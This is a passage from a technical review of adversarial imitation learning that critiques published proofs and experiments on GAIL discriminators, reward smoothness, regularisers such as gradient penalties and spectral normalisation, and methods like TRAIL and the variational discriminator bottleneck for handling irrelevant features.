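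Suppose D falls from 0.75 to 0.50 on every state-action pair as the policy comes to match the expert. GAIL's reward falls from 1.39 to 0.69 per step, and the correct value at a discount factor of 0.99 falls from 139 to 69. One full round of one-step updates removes 1% of the critic's error, so halving the error takes 69 rounds, or about 7 with ten-step targets. If the discriminator keeps changing faster than this, the critic's estimates are always out of date.

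A common way to handle rewards whose scale changes is to normalise returns by their running mean and standard deviation. Blondé and colleagues tested this and a related method called Pop-Art. Neither helped, and on Hopper and Walker2d both did significantly worse than no normalisation within the allowed running time. They argue that this is probably because the running statistics include rewards from earlier versions of the discriminator. Normalisation then slows the critic down early in training, when it has to change quickly.

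The reward does become steadier later in training. That is not proof of success, because it may also settle after the discriminator has overfitted.

### Does a smooth reward guarantee a smooth value?

If peaks in the reward cause peaks in the value, a smooth reward might prevent them. Blondé and colleagues try to prove a version of this for environments and policies with no randomness, where the reward, the dynamics and the policy are all differentiable. Their theorem uses three slopes:

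- d is the Lipschitz constant of the reward.
- A is the largest slope of the dynamics, meaning how much the next state can change when the current state and action change.
- B is the largest slope of the policy, meaning how much the action can change when the state changes.

For functions with several inputs and outputs, they measure A and B with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared partial derivatives. They define C = A² max(1, B²) and state that if γ²C < 1 and the episode never ends,

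$$\|\nabla Q\| \le \frac{d}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2 C}}.$$

The proof traces how a small change in the current state affects later states and actions. The next state changes by at most A times as much, which changes the next action, and so on. The proof bounds the resulting change in each future reward, then adds up these bounds.

The mistake in the preprint's proof is to treat the squared norm of a sum as at most the sum of the squared norms. The proof calls this step the triangle inequality, but that inequality applies to norms, not their squares. For example, two slopes of 1 add up to 2, whose square is 4, while the sum of their squares is only 2.

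A counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let the state be a single number that never changes, let the policy always take the same action, and let the reward be d times the state. Then A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, so all the conditions hold at a discount factor of 0.99. Raising the starting state by 1 raises every future reward by d and the value by 100d, which exceeds the theorem's limit of about 7.1d.

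An earlier lemma contains the same mistake within a single step. Changing the next state affects the reward directly, with slope p, and through the next action, with slope q. The combined slope can be as large as p + Bq, but the lemma bounds it by max(1, B) times √(p² + q²). With p = q = B = 1, the combined slope is 2 and the lemma's bound is 1.41. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the factor max(1, B) should be √(1 + B²), which gives a bound of 2 in this example.

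With both steps corrected, the bound becomes

$$\|\nabla Q\| \le d\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} g^i = \frac{d}{1-g},\qquad g = \gamma A\sqrt{1+B^2},$$

provided that g is less than 1. The table compares the two bounds for a fixed action and a reward of d times the state, again with a discount factor of 0.99.

| Next state | True slope of the value | Preprint's bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the current state | 100d | 7.1d | 100d |
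| Current state times −1 | 0.50d | 7.1d | 100d |

The theorem's main idea still holds. Halving the reward's Lipschitz constant halves the limit on the value's slope, and that limit still depends on how the dynamics and the policy amplify small changes. If g is 0.95, the limit is 20d however long the episode lasts. If g is 1.05, it is about 2,600d with 100 steps left and more than 10²²d with 1,000 steps left. Blondé and colleagues call this growth "compounding variations" and compare it with the compounding errors of behavioural cloning. The growth is greatest at the start of an episode, when the most steps remain.

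The corrected condition is harder to meet, though. With A = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the original theorem allows a policy slope B of up to about 1, while the corrected one requires B to be below about 0.14. Measuring A with the Frobenius norm makes the condition harder still. Hopper's state contains 11 numbers, and if each changes only slightly in one step, the dynamics are close to the identity function, whose Frobenius norm is √11, or about 3.3. With A that large, neither version gives a finite limit for an endless episode. Measuring A by the largest factor by which the dynamics can stretch a small change would reduce it to about 1, and the corrected proof would still hold.

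Even a correct upper bound would not show that a rough reward must fail. Blondé and colleagues claim that if the reward varies by at least d, the value must vary by at least the amount in their bound. This doesn't follow, and the second row of the table is a counterexample. In that row, the state changes sign at every step, so successive rewards largely cancel and the value is only half as steep as the reward.

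The theorem also describes a policy's exact value, not a critic's estimate of it, as Blondé and colleagues acknowledge. The case for smooth rewards therefore rests mainly on experiments.

### Plateaus from a near-perfect discriminator

A constant reward is perfectly smooth, but the policy can learn nothing from it. A near-perfect discriminator gives a nearly constant reward on the pairs that the policy visits, because D is near 0 on all of them.

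GAIL's reward is log(1 + e^x), where x is the discriminator's logit. Its derivative with respect to x is D, so the reward is nearly flat in this region, where D is close to 0. When the policy improves from x = −2 to x = −1, its reward rises by 0.19. When it improves from x = −10 to x = −9, the reward rises by only 0.00008, which small errors in the critic can easily hide. AIRL's reward is the logit itself, so it rises by 1 in both cases. The plateau is therefore partly a result of GAIL's formula, but if the logit is also flat, no formula based on it can give the policy a useful gradient.

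Blondé and colleagues see the same flatness as an advantage. Under GAIL's formula, the slope of the reward is the slope of D divided by 1 − D, so the reward is almost exactly as steep as the discriminator when D is near 0. With log D as the reward, the divisor is D, so at D = 0.01 the reward is 100 times as steep as the discriminator. They compare GAIL's formula to training wheels because the reward is smoothest at the start, when the policy is least trained, and can become steeper as the policy improves. But their argument covers only the values of D that the policy usually gets, which they expect to settle around 0.5. At a memorised expert point, D is close to 1, and GAIL's formula gives a steeper reward than log D.

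GAIL's formula clearly beat the sum of the two rewards, which is AIRL's plain logit, but the gap was smaller on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length. Survival bias would also produce this pattern, so the experiment does not show which formula is better early in training.

### Exploding gradients with deterministic policies

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied how training fails when a discriminator becomes too certain, in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They trained GAIL with three reinforcement learning algorithms that use deterministic policies (DDPG, TD3 and SD3) and compared these with two methods that use stochastic policies, which sample actions from a learned distribution (PPO-GAIL and TSSG). The tasks were Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with 11 random seeds and GAIL's usual reward.

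The deterministic methods learned about ten times faster when they worked, but all three sometimes failed early in training and never recovered. The stochastic methods converged in every run. For Walker2d, Wang and colleagues also recorded the size of the policy's gradients, which exploded in 4 of the 11 SD3 runs. Their failure rate of "over 36%" comes from these 11 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. A difference of 4 failures against 0 would arise by chance about 9% of the time, but the other two deterministic algorithms also failed in some runs, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

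These failures also provide some evidence of plateaus. Wang and colleagues report that the deterministic methods often produced near-zero rewards from the start of training. In the failed runs, a quantity they call P(expert) came very close to 1. They define it in the text as the discriminator's output on expert data, but in the plot's caption as its output on the policy's data. The near-zero rewards fit the first definition better, because GAIL's formula would give the policy a large reward if the discriminator's output on the policy's actions were close to 1.

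#### The theoretical explanation

Wang and colleagues treat a deterministic policy as the limit of a Gaussian policy, which picks actions from a bell curve. In one dimension, let h be the policy's average action, σ the standard deviation and a the expert's action. The policy's gradient then contains the factor

$$\frac{a-h}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the policy's action differs from the expert's, this factor grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero. They conclude that the gradient is at least as likely to explode as the two actions are to differ, and that a stochastic policy avoids this because its σ stays fixed.

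But their formula also multiplies this factor by the policy's probability density at the expert's action, which the last step of the proof ignores. The density shrinks much faster than the factor grows. For a difference of 0.5 between the two actions:

| σ | Factor (a − h)/σ² | Factor times density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.0007 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The formula's remaining terms do not grow fast enough to reverse this, so the gradient in the formula vanishes when the difference between the actions is fixed. It can explode only when the difference shrinks along with σ, which means the two actions are already close. The proof therefore does not support the paper's claim that the gradient inevitably explodes when the policy is far from the expert.

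Also, DDPG, TD3 and SD3 don't use this formula. They update the policy with the critic's slope at the current action, as in the overfitting cascade. A critic with steep peaks could therefore produce very large gradients even if σ didn't shrink. Wang and colleagues did not measure the critic's slope, so this explanation is also untested.

#### Clipping the reward

Wang and colleagues offer two remedies, one of which is to replace GAIL's reward formula with AIRL's. They prove that AIRL's reward exceeds any given limit over a smaller range of D, which they take to mean that the reward is less likely to explode. But the difference is tiny. With a limit of 5, GAIL's reward exceeds it when D is above 0.99326, and AIRL's when D is above 0.99331. If AIRL's formula does make training more stable, the smaller range is unlikely to be the reason.

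The other remedy is CREDO, short for "Clipping REward of Discriminator Outlier". The main text describes it as capping the reward at 5. The pseudocode in the supplement instead removes every expert sample whose reward is 5 or more before each discriminator update, then computes the policy's rewards without a cap.

The cap and the filter should have different effects. A cap lowers the tallest peaks but doesn't help a policy whose rewards are all close to zero. The filter stops the discriminator from training further on expert samples it already classifies with more than 99.3% certainty. This limits the discriminator's overfitting, so it could reduce both peaks and plateaus. If the discriminator separates the data perfectly, the filter removes all the expert samples until the discriminator becomes less certain again.

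Wang and colleagues added CREDO to SD3 and again ran 11 seeds per method with otherwise identical settings. On all three tasks, returns varied less between runs and fewer runs failed with a return near zero. The method also needed about a tenth as much data as PPO-GAIL. They report these results as box plots without giving the number of failed runs with CREDO, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Since clipping made little difference to GAIL's formula in Orsini and colleagues' experiments, any benefit may come from the filter. Comparing the cap alone with the filter alone would test this.

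Overfitting may not be necessary for this kind of failure. Wang and colleagues used one million expert data points, while Blondé and colleagues used about 500. Memorising individual points is much harder with a million of them, yet some runs still failed. Early in training, a discriminator can separate expert data from policy data without memorising anything.

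## Does forcing the reward to be smooth improve imitation?

Most attempts to remove peaks, plateaus and noise from the reward use regularisers, which change how the discriminator trains. Some limit the slope of the discriminator's output directly. Others come from ordinary classification and make the discriminator weaker or its task harder. Regularisers often help, but researchers disagree about whether smoothness is the reason and whether agents need them.

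### How a gradient penalty changes the reward

The gradient penalty comes from image generation, where a type of network called a Wasserstein critic needs a slope of at most 1. Early versions enforced this by clipping the network's weights, which disrupted training. The gradient penalty instead adds a term to the training loss. Blondé and colleagues use the same term for imitation:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla D(z)\|-k)^2\big].$$

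Here z is a point in the space of states and actions, ∇D(z) is the gradient of the discriminator's output at that point, k is the target norm (usually 1), and λ is the penalty's strength (usually 10). To choose z, the algorithm draws one expert state-action pair and one stored policy pair, then picks a random point on the line between them.

Suppose the expert holds the robot's single joint at 0.50 and the policy holds it at 0.30. If D is a narrow spike that rises from 0 to 1 over the last 0.01 before the expert's angle, its slope there is 100. The penalty is 98,010 on that stretch and averages about 4,900 over the whole line between the two angles. A broad tent with a slope of 2 has a penalty of only 10. A ramp with a slope of 1 has no penalty, but D can then rise by only 0.2 between the policy and the expert, for example from 0.4 to 0.6.

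The penalty therefore stops the discriminator from sharply separating inputs that are close together. If the slope is at most k, the values of D at two points can differ by at most k times the distance between them. A policy that almost matches the expert must then get almost the same reward as the expert.

The target slope of 1 comes from image generation, where an ideal Wasserstein critic has a slope of exactly 1 along these lines. The slope of GAIL's ideal classifier instead depends on the ratio of the expert's visits to the policy's, so for GAIL the target is a convention that only experiments can justify.

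Blondé and colleagues compared the formula, which also penalises slopes below 1, with a one-sided version that penalises only slopes above 1, and the results were similar. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from limiting steep slopes rather than from discouraging plateaus. One reason to expect this is that D can rise by at most 1 in total, so along a line of length 5 its average slope can't exceed 0.2, however strongly the penalty pushes it up.

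It also matters whether the slope limit applies to D or to its logit. Blondé and colleagues limit the slope of D, while Orsini and colleagues limit the slope of the logit. The logit is much steeper than D where D is close to 1, so a limit on D still allows a very steep reward at a memorised expert point. AIRL's reward is the logit itself, and GAIL's reward and log D never change faster than the logit, so limiting the logit's slope to 1 limits the slope of all three rewards to at most 1.

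### Other ways to restrain the discriminator

**Spectral normalisation** limits the slope everywhere, whereas a gradient penalty acts only at the points it samples. It divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch its input. If the activation functions between the layers don't stretch their inputs either, the logit's slope can't exceed 1.

The discriminator's actual slope may be far below this limit. For example, if one layer keeps the first coordinate of its input and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse, each layer has a maximum stretch of 1, but together they shrink both coordinates to a tenth. Spectral normalisation can therefore make a discriminator much flatter than intended.

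**Mixup** trains the discriminator on blends of expert and policy data. A point 30% of the way from a policy point to an expert point has the label 0.3, so D learns a ramp between the two. With only one point of each kind, the ramp's slope is 1 divided by the distance between them, which is 5 for the robot at 0.30. Mixup replaces the plateaus between the data with slopes, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on how steep they can be.

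**Label smoothing** replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number, which Blondé and colleagues drew uniformly between 0.7 and 1.2 (mean 0.95). Where there is only expert data, the best output is D = 0.95, so GAIL's reward peaks at about 3.0 instead of growing without limit. But the peaks can be as narrow as before, and the robot's spike would still have a slope of 95.

**Dropout** switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so the output can't depend on just a few. Orsini and colleagues got the best results when they dropped 50% of the inputs and 75% of the hidden units. Blondé and colleagues cite earlier work in which dropping a share r of the units multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r. Many software libraries cancel this factor by scaling up the remaining units, so any smoothing must then come from what the network learns.

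**Weight decay** shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Orsini and colleagues found that a decay coefficient of 10 worked best, which is much larger than the usual values in supervised learning. They used the AdamW optimiser. At each step, its gradient update changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, while decay shrinks the weight by 10 times the learning rate times its current value. The two balance at a weight of about 0.1, so this setting in effect limits how large any weight can become.

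An **entropy bonus** changes only the discriminator's loss, by rewarding outputs near 0.5. The positive-unlabelled loss is also a change only to the loss, and it treats some of the policy's data as possibly expert-like. Other work tries to stabilise the whole game between policy and discriminator, as C-GAIL (2024) does using control theory.

### Does an agent need a smoothness penalty?

Blondé and colleagues experimented on simulated robots, from a double pendulum with one action to a humanoid with 376 state variables and 17 actions. They used up to ten demonstrations per task, each cut to about 50 steps. Every experiment used five base seeds with 16 parallel workers each. They count this as 80 seeds, but the workers average their gradients at every update and share the same weights, so there are only five independent runs.

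Blondé and colleagues found that their off-policy agents earned almost no reward without a regulariser. Spectral normalisation helped slightly, and adding label smoothing to it helped considerably more, but the agents were still far below the expert. With a gradient penalty, the agents came close to the expert, and adding label smoothing made little difference. Agents with the penalty did much better than those without it on every task except the double pendulum. The researchers conclude that the penalty is necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance in their setting.

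On-policy agents could learn without the penalty. They reached their best performance sooner without it on Ant and HalfCheetah, but the penalty sped up learning on Hopper, Walker2d and especially Humanoid.

Orsini and colleagues got excellent results from off-policy agents with no explicit regulariser on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, four tasks that Blondé and colleagues had also used. The regularisers improved performance on these tasks only slightly or not at all. The comparison used 30 random seeds and the best value Orsini and colleagues had found for each hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training). They object that Blondé and colleagues tested only one hyperparameter configuration.

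The most likely cause of the disagreement is tuning, particularly of the discriminator's learning rate. The tasks and the number of demonstrations can't explain it, since Orsini and colleagues used 11 demonstrations and also kept every twentieth step. Without a regulariser, the best discriminator learning rate in their main experiment was 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the reinforcement learning algorithm. Lower rates brought no further improvement. The entropy bonus and the positive-unlabelled loss also needed a very low rate. The gradient penalty was much less sensitive to the rate, as were regularisers that act on the network itself, such as spectral normalisation and dropout.

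Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low learning rate is itself a regulariser. They used Adam, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so over a million steps a weight can move by about 1 at the low rate and about 100 at a rate of 0.0001. A discriminator trained at the low rate therefore has less chance to develop sharp peaks around the expert's data. Its reward also changes more slowly, which gives the critic more time to adjust. Either effect could explain the result, and the experiments don't separate them.

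This finding contradicts the claim that off-policy imitation needs a gradient penalty, but the penalty can still be useful. Orsini and colleagues used the simulator's true reward to choose the discriminator's learning rate separately for each task. Most real imitation problems have no such reward, so a regulariser that works across many learning rates is valuable, even if a perfectly tuned agent wouldn't need it.

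The regularisers mattered more on harder tasks, such as Humanoid and those with a five-fingered robot hand. Spectral normalisation performed best overall, and the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay performed nearly as well. The order was the same when Orsini and colleagues compared each regulariser at its best setting.

Regularisation also helped more on tasks with human demonstrations. On those tasks, smaller discriminators and lower discriminator learning rates also worked better, probably because the discriminator can easily memorise a person's habits and hesitations.

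Blondé and colleagues reply that the two methods that limit the slope explicitly, spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty, are always among the top performers. They argue that dropout, weight decay and mixup encourage smoothness implicitly, so their success supports the same explanation. This is plausible, but it makes the smoothness explanation hard to test, because almost anything that stops a discriminator from fitting its data perfectly will also tend to reduce its slopes. It also doesn't explain the good results without a regulariser, unless slow training counts as smoothing.

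A better test would measure the slopes of discriminators trained with different regularisers, then check whether smoother ones produce better policies even when they classify the data equally well. If dropout worked just as well with a much steeper discriminator, smoothness couldn't be the main reason dropout works.

### Where should the discriminator be smooth?

Blondé and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing the points at which to apply the gradient penalty. The standard version picks points on lines between policy data and expert data. DRAGAN adds random noise to expert data, and a third version, which they call NAGARD, adds the same noise to policy data. All three used a target slope of 1 and a penalty strength of 10.

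Each version closed much of the gap to the expert on almost every task, but the standard one generally achieved the highest returns and learned most steadily. The other two, especially DRAGAN, became unstable late in training on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

Blondé and colleagues explain this by arguing that the policy needs guidance in the region it has to cross to reach the expert. The lines between policy and expert cover that region, and a smooth reward along them works like a series of gradually harder lessons. The lines also get shorter as the policy improves, so the penalty concentrates on the small differences that remain. The noise in the other two versions stays the same size, so late in training it mostly lands on points the policy will never visit.

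The size of that noise limits what the comparison can show. Its variance was 10 for every input, while the observations lay between −5 and 5. Walker2d has 17 state variables and 6 action variables, so a noisy point typically lies about 15 units from the original. At that distance, it hardly matters whether the noise was added to expert data or policy data, and Blondé and colleagues found that the two versions gave similar results. The experiment therefore shows that the standard version beats smoothing over a very wide region, but not that it would beat smoothing close to the expert's data, which is the more direct remedy for narrow peaks.

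Blondé and colleagues also measured how consistently the policy chose actions where the discriminator's slope stayed within its limit, and this strongly predicted the policy's return. But the policy's success could also explain why the slope stayed within the limit. Once a policy matches the expert, the discriminator's output should become flat at about 0.5, which would keep its slope low. They also varied the strength of the penalty and the points where it was applied. This is better evidence than a correlation across identical runs, but both changes also affect how well the discriminator can classify.

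Finally, Blondé and colleagues propose PURPLE, an add-on that makes the learned reward more pessimistic before the policy trains on it. PURPLE covers a large class of reward-shaping methods, and they offer proofs that it makes the underlying method more robust, by which they mean that a function has a smaller Lipschitz constant. Any of these proofs that depend on their flawed bound on the value's slope would need to be redone.

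A smaller Lipschitz constant is also a weak guarantee of better imitation by itself, because halving every reward halves the constant without changing which policy is best. An experiment has to compare returns to show that PURPLE improves imitation.

### What too much smoothing costs

Blondé and colleagues tested the extreme case by setting the target slope to 0. With the usual penalty strength, the agents performed poorly, because a discriminator with no slope gives the same reward everywhere. A target of 0 worked only when the penalty was very weak. With a target of 1, a weaker penalty made the results worse, so the target and the penalty strength have to be chosen together.

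Orsini and colleagues found that a target of 1 was slightly better on most tasks, but 0 was significantly better for learning to hammer a nail from human demonstrations. Their best penalty strength was 1, a tenth of Blondé and colleagues' setting, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because one penalty acts on the logit and the other on D.

Even a moderate limit on slope can leave small but important errors almost unpenalised. Suppose D is 0.5 at the expert's angle, and the robot's joint is off by 0.01. If the slope of D is at most 1, GAIL's reward falls by no more than about 0.02 per step, or 3% of the 0.69 that the expert's angle earns. If the same limit applies to the logit instead, the reward falls by at most 0.005. An error of this size is harmless in walking but could mean failure in threading a needle, and noise in the critic could easily be larger than the difference in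 reward.

Rescaling the inputs also changes how strict the penalty is. If an angle is measured in degrees, a maximum slope of 1 lets the reward change by about 57 per radian. If it is measured in radians, the same limit lets the reward change by only 1 per radian. This may be why Orsini and colleagues found that the effect of a regulariser sometimes depended strongly on how they normalised the discriminator's inputs, for example on Ant. Blondé and colleagues found that normalising these inputs with running statistics mostly hurt their agents, so they left it out.

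More recently, Chirra and colleagues compared five discriminator settings by training on-policy agents on three simplified Atari games. The table shows the agents' returns, scaled so that the expert scores 1. The first four columns of numbers are for GAIL's formula, and the last is the average for DAIL, the formula found by their automated search.

| Regulariser | Asterix | Breakout | Space Invaders | GAIL average | DAIL average |
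|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

On average, GAIL did best without a regulariser. The gradient penalty lowered the average only because of Asterix, where the return fell from 1.18 to 0.52. On Space Invaders the return rose from 0.61 to 0.81, about twice the standard error of the difference. The rise on Breakout was too small to distinguish from chance. DAIL showed the same pattern more clearly, with returns falling from 0.88 to 0.66 on Asterix and rising by about 0.2 on each of the other games.

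Return on Asterix is also a poor measure of imitation in this experiment. A policy with a return of 1.44 plays much better than the expert, so it can't be behaving exactly as the expert does. In their search, Chirra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrations. Ranking the regularisers by that distance would show whether the unregularised agents were imitating more closely or just scoring more points.

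The learning rates may also have favoured training without a regulariser. On these games, the discriminator's rate was 0.0003, while the policy's started at 0.005, about 17 times higher. If a slow discriminator is already regularised, as Orsini and colleagues suspect, an extra penalty helps less. These agents were also on-policy, and Blondé and colleagues had found that on-policy agents often work without a penalty.

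Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser in Orsini and colleagues' study, but it barely helped in Blondé and colleagues' experiments and gave GAIL its lowest average on the Atari games. One possible reason for the low average is that spectral normalisation limits how much the discriminator's logit can change when the screen changes slightly. Each game's screen is a small grid of zeros and ones, so moving one object by one cell changes the input by a distance of only 1.41. The logit can then change by at most 1.41, even if that move decides whether the player survives.

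The reward formula may worsen the effect of a discriminator that is too flat. If the logits stay between −1 and 0, GAIL's reward ranges from 0.31 to 0.69, so the best behaviour gets about twice as much reward as the worst. DAIL's reward ranges from 0.03 to 0.25, a nearly eightfold difference. A steeper formula can partly make up for the flat discriminator, which would explain why DAIL still averaged 0.80 with spectral normalisation while GAIL averaged 0.32.

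Blondé and colleagues also used GAIL's reward formula when spectral normalisation failed, whereas Orsini and colleagues pooled results from several formulas. Orsini and colleagues chose both the formula and the regulariser at random, so splitting their results by formula would test this explanation without new experiments.

Chirra and colleagues also replaced GAIL's classifier with a Wasserstein critic, keeping the gradient penalty. The critic scored 0.52 on Asterix and 0.91 on Breakout, almost the same as the 0.52 and 0.85 GAIL scored with the penalty. Its best learning rate was 0.003, ten times their usual discriminator rate, which fits Orsini and colleagues' finding that a penalised discriminator doesn't have to learn slowly.

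## When does the discriminator reward or punish irrelevant features?

Limiting the slope of a reward does not determine which features it responds to. If the demonstrations show a robot with a light gripper and the policy controls one with a dark gripper, even a very smooth discriminator can tell them apart by colour. A feature like this, which helps separate the two data sources but has nothing to do with the task, is called an artefact. Lighting, an operator's pauses and the length of the recordings can also be artefacts.

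### Why the problem grows as the policy improves

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) explain why artefacts matter more late in training. An untrained policy fails at the task, so the discriminator can recognise the expert by its success or by the artefact. As the policy succeeds more often, success distinguishes it less well from the expert, and the discriminator has to rely more on the artefact.

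To see how strong this pressure becomes, suppose the expert always succeeds, the policy succeeds in a share p of its episodes, and the discriminator can see only whether an episode succeeded. The ideal D is 1/(1 + p) for a success and 0 for a failure. The training loss is the average of −log D over the expert's episodes plus the average of −log(1 − D) over the policy's. An artefact that separated the sources perfectly would reduce this loss to zero, so the last column shows how much the loss could fall if the discriminator used one.

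| Policy's success rate | Ideal D for a success | GAIL's reward for a success | Loss that an artefact could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.62 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 2.40 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

Labelling successful policy episodes 0 doesn't by itself stop the reward from distinguishing success from failure. In the table, even when almost every episode succeeds, a success still earns about 0.69 and a failure earns nothing. This difference disappears once the discriminator uses the artefact, because D is then close to 0 for all of the policy's episodes, and so is GAIL's reward, whatever the policy does.

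A discriminator can give successful behaviour low scores (false negatives), which deprives the policy of a learning signal, or give poor behaviour high scores (false positives), which the policy can learn to exploit. An artefact the policy can't change, such as the colour of the gripper, lowers its reward but gives it nothing to exploit. But if the expert always pauses before grasping, a policy could in principle get reward by pausing without ever grasping anything.

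### Memorised block positions

Żołna and colleagues studied simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block while two irrelevant blocks lay nearby. The starting positions of the extra blocks identified the demonstrations. The discriminator memorised all 100 starting layouts and classified its training data perfectly. With a strengthened version of GAIL, the task was complete at about 165 of 200 steps without the extra blocks and about 30 with them.

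Two checks support this explanation. The same method did much better when the policy's training episodes started from the recorded layouts, so that block positions no longer showed whether data came from the expert or the policy. In the second check, the discriminator's output approached 1 on the demonstrations it had trained on but fell below 0.5 on 25 newly collected ones, so it was classifying unfamiliar expert behaviour as the policy's.

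Their remedy, TRAIL (task-relevant adversarial imitation learning), uses the first ten frames of each episode. Hardly any task behaviour has happened by then, so a feature that separates the expert's early frames from the policy's is probably an artefact. Let G be the usual GAIL objective, which the discriminator's training raises. TRAIL raises

$$G(s_E, s_\pi) - \mathbf{1}[\text{accuracy} \ge \tfrac12]\;G(\hat s_E, \hat s_\pi)$$

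instead, where the first term covers ordinary frames and the second covers early ones. The indicator equals 1 when the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly and 0 otherwise. Training therefore undoes whatever the discriminator has learned about the early frames, until its accuracy on them is below chance.

TRAIL also restarts the policy's episode when the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten consecutive steps. Frames of successful behaviour then rarely enter the policy's data, which makes the discriminator less likely to rely on artefacts. The strengthened GAIL also had this early stopping, so the comparison isolates the effect of the early frames. With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180, compared with GAIL's 30. TRAIL also reached expert level on four tasks without deliberate artefacts, including an insertion task on which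 the strengthened GAIL failed completely.

The early frames alone are not sufficient. Both methods trained the discriminator on images with random changes in brightness, cropping and rotation. Without these changes, TRAIL's score with the extra blocks dropped to about 10. Using early frames also can't suppress an artefact that appears only later in an episode, such as a pause before the grasp. Adding later frames doesn't solve this, because they contain behaviour that the reward should depend on, and performance gradually fell when Żołna and colleagues used more than 20 frames.

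"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" also trained policies on the reward a discriminator would give if an irrelevant feature let it perfectly identify expert frames, which is 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every frame from the policy. On the simple lifting task, the policy still reached about half of TRAIL's score, because the replay data included the demonstrations and the critic could learn that states leading to expert frames have a high value. With the extra blocks, the score stayed below 5.

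### Limiting how much information the discriminator receives

TRAIL requires someone to choose frames that contain no task behaviour. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) instead limits how much information the classifier receives about the input. An encoder network turns each state into the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the classifier receives a random draw from that curve in place of the state. Training penalises the KL divergence, a measure of how far the curve is from a fixed standard one. The average divergence is an upper bound on the mutual information between the state and the draw, or how much the draw reveals about the state. Training adjusts the penalty's weight to hold this average at a chosen limit, 0.5 in the imitation experiments.

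A classifier needs one bit of information, or 0.69 in natural-logarithm units, to tell two equally common sources apart without error. If the limit of 0.5 is in those units, as is usual for this penalty, even the best possible classifier must be wrong about 5% of the time. But Peng and colleagues compute the policy's reward from the encoder's mean, without the random draw, so the limit constrains what the classifier learns during training but doesn't cap the information in the reward.

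They trained a simulated humanoid on motion-capture recordings, with one demonstration per skill and three random seeds. The table gives the average error in joint rotation, in radians.

| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
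| Bottleneck with gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The bottleneck cut GAIL's error by roughly half or more on the four acrobatic skills. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the discriminator's inputs was less effective on all five skills. But these results don't show that the bottleneck removed artefacts, because it also keeps the discriminator from becoming too certain, which is the main benefit Peng and colleagues claim for it.

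The video experiment is more informative about artefacts. The humanoid had to learn to run from images alone, and only the version with the bottleneck succeeded. Its discriminator responded mostly to connected patches of pixels around the running figure, while the response of GAIL's discriminator was less structured. The bottleneck also produced larger gradients, so better guidance could again explain part of the success.

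Peng and colleagues also added the bottleneck to AIRL and tested whether the learned reward still worked in a mirror image of the maze it was learned in. In a maze with two internal walls, new policies trained on the reward had an average return of 156.5 with the bottleneck and −0.1 without it, when both versions used a gradient penalty. The reward learned with the bottleneck therefore depended less on the original layout. In a simpler maze, the two versions performed equally well.

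Reed and colleagues (2018) restrict the discriminator's capacity instead. They train a tiny classifier on fixed image features, which come either from a convolutional network with random weights or from the critic. Random features make the exact positions of irrelevant blocks harder to recover, and the critic's features should favour information that helps predict future reward. Żołna and colleagues tested both versions. Only TRAIL and the random-feature version with early stopping beat behavioural cloning on the task with extra blocks, and TRAIL scored clearly higher of the two.

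Żołna and colleagues argue that no general limit on the discriminator can solve the problem. To reward lifting, the discriminator must be able to locate the red block in the image, and this ability also lets it locate the other blocks. Spectral normalisation, for example, helped only slightly and still failed when there were extra blocks. A strict limit could even make the problem worse when the artefact is simpler than the task. The gripper's colour takes at most one bit to encode and separates the sources perfectly, so a discriminator limited to very little information could use all of it to encode the colour. Running the bottleneck on their task with the recoloured gripper would test this.

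### Treating the policy's data as unlabelled

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) trains the discriminator to separate success from failure rather than expert from policy. It treats the demonstrations as examples of success and the policy's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

Let η, the class prior, be the share of successes in the policy's data. The average of −log(1 − D) over this data equals η times its average over the successes plus 1 − η times its average over the failures. Training should lower only the failure part. Nobody knows which of the policy's states belong to it, but the expert's data can stand in for the successes. Subtracting their contribution leaves an estimate of the failure part, and the loss becomes

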